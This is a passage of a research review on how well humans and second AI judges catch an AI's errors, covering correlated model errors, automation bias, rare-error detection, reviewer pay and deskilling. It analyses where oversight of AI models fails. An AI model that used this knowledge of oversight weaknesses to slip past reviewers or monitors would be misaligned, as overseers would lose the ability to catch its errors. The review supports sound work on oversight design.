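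Seeing AI suggestions also had a different effect than in the later study. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. So the suggestions did not clearly make people catch fewer of the AI's errors, perhaps because the AI had low confidence on these questions and its suggestions were less persuasive.

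The most encouraging results come from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) compared 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models on 2,133 written cases. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one physician's list still improved every model's accuracy, with the smallest gain for the best model.

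This doesn't contradict the rule that a weaker judge can never improve a yes-or-no vote between two, because these were ranked lists of up to five diagnoses. A computer combined them by scoring each diagnosis as one divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source. Suppose the AI has a weight of 1 and the physician 0.6. If the AI ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, they score 1 and 0.5. If the physician ranks the clot first, its score rises by 0.6 to 1.1 and it moves to the top. If the physician's first choice is a diagnosis the AI leaves out, it scores only 0.6, which can't displace the AI's first choice but can put it second on the list for someone to investigate.

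Having thousands of possible diagnoses also helps, because two judges who are both wrong will often name different diseases. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence that they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong judges always give the same answer.

When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, a single physician had included it 30–38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55–65% of the time. Across all cases, single physicians listed the right diagnosis 51% of the time. The same gap appears in all three studies:

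| Study | People right overall | People right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, committees of three | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, majority of people | 49.9% | about 29% |
| Zöller and colleagues, single physicians | 51% | 30–38% |

In these studies, people caught 55% to 75% as many of the AI's errors as expected from their overall scores. Part of the shortfall is probably because some cases are hard for everyone, as in the difficulty model for redundant software.

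The medical study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, and its best model missed the right diagnosis in about a third of cases. The editors of the case collection may also have preferred instructive cases to ordinary ones. Combining lists should still work with a better model, but physicians would have fewer misses to correct.

### Forecasts, where the errors overlapped

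Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that someone making numerical predictions, without knowing how good an AI's forecasts are, is guaranteed to gain from them if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee holds only when the AI's forecasts are informative enough and the person's own are noisy enough. With the roles exchanged, so that a person of unknown skill is added to an AI, a more accurate AI means the two can share less error before the guarantee disappears.

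They then compared forecasts by people with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216.

The first number probably overstates how alike people and models are. Two forecasters who answer 50% on every yes-or-no question because nobody could know the answers would make identical errors, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if neither copied the other. The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% every time would give 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Something about the questions or the scoring therefore seems to have affected both people and models.

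In the more informative social science result, people were the better judges, and adding the AI's predictions reduced the squared error of their adjusted forecasts by about 3%. When Byun and Wilder told the AI to reason like a contrarian, its error grew by almost a quarter, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.338, and the improvement from combining the two rose to about 6%. The weaker judge became more useful despite losing accuracy, because its mistakes differed more from people's. The correlation became negative in only this one of 12 combinations of prompt, model and task, so the method isn't reliable yet.

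### Would a second AI be a better check?

Shi and colleagues also compared people with a second AI on the same questions. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's was 0.60. From these results we can work out how well each would check Sonnet on the test questions:

| Check on Sonnet | Own accuracy | Sonnet's errors caught | Sonnet's right answers contradicted |
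|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 24% | 15% |
| Committee of three people | 64.6% | 37% | 22% |

People caught about 50% more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were no more accurate than Gemini. They caught more errors on seven of the eight datasets, and on all eight they correctly answered some questions that both models missed. They also raised more false alarms, but the number per error caught was similar, at about 1.2 for people and 1.3 for Gemini. People were the better check mainly because they caught more errors, as their objections were only slightly more reliable.

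*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a similar difference when people and four AI models judged whether 999 images of legal evidence were real or synthetic. Whether a person was right had a correlation of 0.26–0.34 with whether a model was right, compared with 0.66–0.84 between models.

Using a second AI from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did pairs of accurate models, even those with different designs and makers. One pair of models from different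 companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same for recent models that judge other models' answers. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. Mixing stronger and weaker models added more independent evidence, so using a less capable AI is one way to make an AI check more independent.

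A second model is particularly weak as a check on confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on the most confident mistakes of a cheaper type of AI that scores answers against written criteria. The language models gave the same wrong score in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with an expected 50%. If people's confident errors differ even moderately from these, a human check could catch some that a second model misses, though the study didn't test people.

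### Larger panels of AI judges

If one extra AI catches too few errors, an organisation could add many. In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose answers are combined. Its benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. For two numerical predictions, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the two predictions.

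Suppose the right value is 10, the AI says 11 and a second judge says 7. Their average is 9, which has a squared error of 1, the same as the AI's alone. If the second judge says 13 instead, their error is the same size but in the same direction as the AI's, and the average is 12, with a squared error of 4. Over many cases, if neither judge is biased overall and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, a plain average improves on the AI when the second judge's typical error is less than 1.54 times the AI's. If the correlation is 0.6, the limit falls to 1.23. A person whose errors are less correlated with the AI's can therefore be noticeably less accurate than a second AI and still be the better partner, up to a point.

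For yes-or-no verdicts, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that were checking facts, mathematics, code and the truth of answers. They model each vote as a mixture of an impression that all the models share and noise that belongs to one model. The shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variation. If each model is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of models is

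Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With independent votes the error rate would fall to zero, but with any shared component it stops at this floor.

ρ averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. This is a correlation between underlying impressions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. Asking one model several times was almost useless, because its answers had a ρ close to 1. The third column below uses the 0.6 average, and the fourth uses a higher value that fits another set of results.

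| Accuracy of each AI | Error rate of one AI | Unlimited panel, ρ = 0.6 | Unlimited panel, ρ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 13.9% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.66% |

The higher value comes from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on questions that were mostly easy for them. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the questions. The average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.11%, and reproducing the observed 3.3% required a ρ of 0.88. Measuring models two at a time can badly underestimate how often a whole panel fails together. Some of the questions that every model missed may have wrong reference answers, which would exaggerate the overlap.

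A simple majority vote among models often does no better than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the majority vote of 32 models beat the best single model on only one of three tasks.

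These failures arise partly because a majority vote counts weak and strong models equally. Li and Hai show that the number of approvals required also matters. When they chose that number according to how serious each of the two kinds of error is, the average loss was 13% lower than with a majority vote, even if they treated the models as independent. It was 16% lower when they accounted for correlations between the models. An organisation that already has several AI judges may therefore gain more by changing how it combines their votes than by adding another judge.

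### Independence against accuracy and cost

The evidence fairly consistently favours people on independence. The evidence that this independence outweighs a large gap in accuracy is weaker, because the committees compared directly with Gemini were about as accurate as Gemini. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people trailed the AI by 19 points and got about three questions wrong that the AI had answered correctly for every AI error they caught.

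People are also expensive. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session that they expected to last an hour. At that rate, three people who each spend a minute on a question cost 75 cents. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a second AI costs one cent a question, and the people and the second AI keep the catch rates and false alarm rates from the comparison with Sonnet. Each error caught would then cost about $200 with the people and about $4 with the second AI. In both cases, someone would also have to deal with about 60 false alarms for each error caught, which could easily cost more than the checking.

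Even so, if an error costs $10,000, paying $200 to catch one that no AI would find is worthwhile, provided the false alarms are cheap to resolve. An organisation that already uses several AI judges needs to know what share of their joint errors people still catch. It can't learn this from disagreements between the judges, because an error they all miss looks like ordinary agreement. People would have to examine a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree, without seeing their verdicts first.

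## Experiments in which people review an AI's answer

At work, reviewers usually see the AI's diagnosis, report or code before judging the case themselves, and then decide whether to accept it. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, people who saw an AI's suggestions caught far fewer of its errors than people who didn't. Across many other experiments with a similar setup, adding a weaker person to a stronger AI reduced accuracy on average.

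### How an answer creates shared errors

A person who would make different mistakes from an AI when working alone may make the same ones after reading its answer. One reason is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. For example, a doctor who has just read that an AI rated a heartbeat "normal" may need to hear a louder murmur before calling it abnormal. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little attention to evidence against it.

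Some deference to a more accurate AI is reasonable, but a person who copies its answers catches a smaller share of its errors, even as their own accuracy rises.

People can also count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both reacted to the same smudge on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treated the two flags as separate evidence would wrongly put the chance at 83%.

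### What the reviews found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation).

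| Human-AI combination compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. Only the last row describes a weaker human check, and in that row the human-AI combination scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone.

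In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input and could override it in either direction. The result is therefore strong evidence against letting a weaker person decide, but it is less informative about vetoes or escalation.

In an experiment by Ángel Cabrera's group, people given an AI's predictions did better than the AI on one task and worse on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the predictions. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the predictions, four points below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

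The results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Most of the AI systems were also older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, they found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. It comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first, because few researchers measured the AI's performance alone.

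Reviews of medical studies suggest the same conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for human-AI teams, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

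### People who already knew the answer

In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had ordinary people discuss difficult questions with a language model. These people did better than either the model alone or people without it, which seemed to show that people could improve on an AI's own answers. Bowman's group suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of people's conversations with the model. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly), and people who sent none did best. This suggests that people gave the answer if they knew it and otherwise copied the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.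 The pattern did not appear in a second task, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read, so they could not have known the answers.

The simple strategy of answering what you know and copying the AI otherwise can produce a large gain. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of questions and nothing about the rest, and the AI is right 70% of the time on both kinds. People who use this strategy are right 79% of the time, nine percentage points more than the AI, without evaluating any of its arguments. They also catch 30% of its errors. That share would stay the same if the AI improved equally on both kinds of question, but it would fall to zero if the AI learned everything that people know. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models improve.

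They then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards, still below the AI's 75%. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes this experiment in full.

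Each person faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer, a conditional catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies that people also failed to accept about 100 of the AI's 576 right answers.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20, the AI switched to supporting the right answer. In another 12, the person learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, used an outside source or apparently clicked the wrong button. In the remaining 40, people got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Only these 40, or 21% of the AI's errors, look like successful checking.

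The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain to each examine 48 answers from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers knew it was usually but not always correct, and they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The half who also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 were right 73% of the time, and the other half 74%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer, despite roughly 1,700 hours of research in total.

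People even became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to expose an error. Suppose a layperson's research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If the AI had a 75% chance of being right before the search, finding nothing should raise that chance to only 79%.

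A lawyer or a surgeon would presumably have found more of the errors. The experiments show that effort and internet access can do little to make up for missing expertise, at least on questions this specialised.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Medical training did not solve the problem in an experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 30 were doctors and 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, after learning that it had been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

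With the AI's help, participants were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings, about nine percentage points below the AI alone. As the AI got worse, they outperformed it but did worse than people who had not yet seen its recommendations. On the last ten, they were right 58% of the time. The AI was wrong on all ten, so 58% is also their conditional catch rate.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

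Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case themselves. Judging first didn't help overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. That difference is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there was no sign of the protection the researchers had expected.

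The judge-first group's first answers did not become noticeably less accurate as the AI failed, so the participants still had the skill to disagree with it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

The final block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. The mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warned them. A real AI is also unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice.

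### When overlapping evidence makes advice harmful

Counting the same evidence twice can make a person and an AI together less accurate than the better of the two alone, even if the person doesn't trust machines too much. Suppose an AI averages three equally reliable test results, A, B and C, and a doctor has seen only A. The doctor knows that the AI used three results, so they give its estimate three times the weight of their own. The final estimate is (2A + B + C)/4, which counts A twice. If each result has an independent error with variance 1, the AI's estimate has a variance of about 0.333 and the final estimate has a variance of 0.375, so the doctor should have left the AI's estimate alone. If the doctor had instead seen a fourth result, D, the same weights would have reduced the variance to 0.25.

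Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and work out its effects as an AI improves. In their model, the person and the AI each see some of a common pool of clues. Write h for the amount of information the person has, a for the amount the AI has, and k for what everyone knows beforehand. (Information here means precision, or one divided by the variance.) The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person has too. A person who treats the AI's advice as independent of their own information has an average squared error of

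1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a.

The first term is the error without any overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(k + h), and the AI alone 1/(k + a). With k and h both equal to 1, the formulas give the range of AI ability over which the assisted person does better than both:

| Overlap | AI's information, as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5.7 |
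| 25% | up to 2.6 |
| 50% | up to 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | never |

Below the range, the AI's advice makes the person's answers worse, while above it the person's review makes the AI's answers worse. If the person already knows half of the AI's clues, their review stops being useful once the AI has 1.4 times as much information as they do. If they know only 10% of the clues, this happens at 5.7 times as much.

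A person who allowed for the overlap would never make the estimate worse, however capable the AI, so the upper limit comes from how people combine the evidence. In the model, the person also knows exactly how reliable the AI is, which the participants in the heart-sound experiment plainly did not.

Amin and colleagues conclude that relying on the AI alone eventually becomes best if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This conclusion holds only if the AI keeps gaining information. At 10% overlap, an AI whose records contain only five times as much information as the person has could never reach the limit of 5.7.

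### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tried several ways to keep reviewers from simply following the AI. Most had little effect on overall accuracy:

| Remedy | Overall effect | Effect where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer (Schlicker and colleagues) | No improvement | 52% right instead of 65% when the AI always failed |
| AI arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% right instead of 69%, which could be chance | More accurate |
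| AI-written research suggestions (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% right instead of 74% | No less trust in wrong answers |
| Hiding the AI's confidence (Jain and colleagues) | Little difference where the AI was right | Over-reliance remained |

In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two experiments, the arguments for both answers made people follow the AI less and catch more of its errors, but the researchers found this in an analysis they had not planned. The probabilities people gave for their final answers were also less accurate with the arguments than without them.

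The research suggestions made people slower to accept the AI's right answers but no slower to accept its wrong ones. For questions the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

In both experiments, the same company's AI wrote the answers and the help. Critiques from a separate AI might work better. People in the debate study with 507 participants did correct some of their prior beliefs, but those beliefs did not rest on trust in an AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such help than by reading a leading AI's preferred answer and its reasons.

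Hiding the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted people, whether or not they also saw its confidence. When the AI was right, they scored 84% with its confidence and 86% without. The AI had reported low confidence in all these cases, so sending people only the doubtful cases did not prevent over-reliance either. Xu and colleagues also found that when people saw an AI's answers to the questions it was least certain about, they adopted wrong answers more often than not.

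Telling people afterwards whether they were right looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 gave any participants this feedback. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, which left people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its answers, the person and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone if people got feedback (g = +0.30), and worse if they did not (g = −0.31). However, the gain with feedback was not clearly different from zero.

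No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Feedback may also improve accuracy by teaching people to defer. In three studies with detailed data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Such deference would bring the joint accuracy of person and AI closer to the AI's own without helping people catch its errors.

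Another approach is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that did this, but they were again comparing different studies. In the 2024 review, only three experiments fixed the division of work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

Reviews of medical research also cast doubt on the value of judging a case before seeing the AI's output. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. The abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* adds that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. We would expect both findings if part of the benefit came from following a more accurate AI, so they don't settle which order catches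 more errors.

Judging first leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them, an advantage these comparisons don't measure. When the AI failed in the heart-sound experiment, people's first answers were more accurate than their revised ones. A hospital could keep both answers and order a further examination whenever the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, even if the doctor later changed it to agree.

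## Detection when AI errors are rare or subtle

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong in about a quarter of cases or more, so reviewers had plenty of errors to find. A more capable AI may be wrong once in 1,000 or 10,000 cases. People might then catch a smaller share of its errors for four reasons: they stop expecting errors that are so rare, the remaining errors may be harder to recognise, careful checking rarely benefits the person doing it, and people who mostly watch an AI may lose the skill to judge its work.

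### Rare errors

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained a target, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The rarity of the targets caused this increase in misses, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

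Professional training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found it in radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although these probably also reflect how hard the targets were to see. In North American breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. An AI that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would make errors 30 to 40 times less often than these cancers occur.

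Earlier research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals during a long watch, had also suggested that people are more likely to miss an item when it is rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments disappeared quickly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Like an X-ray, an AI's report stays in view while a person checks it, and the person can still miss an error.

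One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose errors look more suspicious than correct outputs by two standard deviations on average. A reviewer who objects to anything above the midpoint catches 84% of errors and wrongly objects to 16% of correct outputs. This threshold minimizes the reviewer's total mistakes if half the outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the best threshold is much higher, and a reviewer who is just as able to tell errors from correct outputs catches only about 10% of errors but objects to just 0.05% of correct outputs. The midpoint would then be the best threshold only if a missed error counted 99 times as much as a false alarm.

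Experiments with people labelling images fit this explanation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of these targets, so a majority vote did not help.

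Inattention may matter more, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer with a higher threshold misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms, while inattention may bring little benefit to offset the misses. All these experiments involved looking at images, so the size of the effect could be quite different for someone checking a legal argument or a program.

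### Subtle errors

Errors can also become harder to recognise without becoming rarer. Researchers can test how this affects detection by planting errors of known difficulty. Some of the clearest results come from AI reviewers, which don't get bored or lose their skills. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The best systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones.

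The review procedure also made a large difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when it followed a structured procedure and 29% when it followed free-form instructions. A structured procedure might help people too, but the study didn't test people.

Comparable figures for people are scarcer. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of both the factual errors and the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Even trained people can miss most errors in fluent text on a subject they know.

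Omissions may be an area where people could add something to an AI check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which used notes of medical consultations, one AI judge flagged 91% of notes with added or altered content but only 20% of notes with something missing. (It also flagged 2% of the sound notes.)

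The physicians caught slightly more than 20% of the omissions, but they were doing a different task and may also have had a higher false alarm rate. Another AI judge caught 37% of the omissions, with 6% false alarms, when told to list the facts of the consultation first and then look for each one in the note. Better instructions may therefore remove part of the apparent human advantage.

People often judge text by features that have little to do with whether it is right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts can work less well on better models. In Iyengar's study, the standard tests let through a larger share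 of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak early model's. A developer who relied on those tests would catch a smaller share of the better model's errors while being just as careful.

None of this shows that human catch rates must fall with each generation of models. Testing that would require giving similar reviewers errors from successive models at the same error rate. Some improvements could even leave errors that are easier to spot, for instance if an AI stopped making subtle reasoning mistakes but still occasionally attached the wrong file.

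### Paying people to find almost nothing

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 working paper, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. Careful checking takes effort, and if the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything looks almost as accurate as one who checks. As the AI improves, an employer therefore has to pay more to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer.

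Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version. The AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e bears a cost c(e) and catches a share q(e) of the errors, so the final output is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose the employer pays R for every correct output. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and their cost by c′(e), where q′ and c′ are the rates at which catches and costs rise with effort. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so the payment that produces a given level of effort is

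R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

If p falls to a tenth of its former value, R has to be ten times as high.

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct output, and a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches half of all errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by half a percentage point, so the bonus has to be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.01%, it has to be at least $20,000, and the reviewer would collect it on nearly every case.

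Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes don't solve the problem if pay depends only on whether final outputs are right. Random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers all require payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero. However, the lower bound proved for these schemes grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

This proof does not cover a bounty for each error caught. At an error rate of 0.01%, a bounty of $20,000 would cost only about $1 per case, because the employer would pay it once in 20,000 cases. But most reviewers would never receive it, and few people would accept a job on those terms. The employer would also need a reliable way to tell which objections were right.

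Real reviewers may also care about doing the job well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own motivation makes the effect smaller. Money also helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but a target's frequency still influenced people more than its reward did.

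*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, but also gave those predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in research on other automated systems, where people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. A reviewer can therefore check too little and still overrule a good AI too often.

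Replacing the person with a second AI doesn't necessarily remove the incentive problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written financial summaries. Its instructions counted each look at the source documents as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines of a summary was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of summaries contained an error. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though not exactly as the theory predicted. Because checking takes time, doing less of it when errors are rare can be reasonable for an AI as well as for a person.

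### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators practise less as a machine does more, and are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry that training an AI on the approvals of inattentive reviewers could make its errors harder to notice.

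The best-known recent evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this was an observational comparison over short periods in one country. Different patients, seasonal changes or other trends might explain some or all of the drop.

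A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
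| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change in the Norwegian study was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. For experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp after the period with AI ranges from a 24% reduction to a 12% increase. The Polish study's estimate was a 31% reduction, so the Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size.

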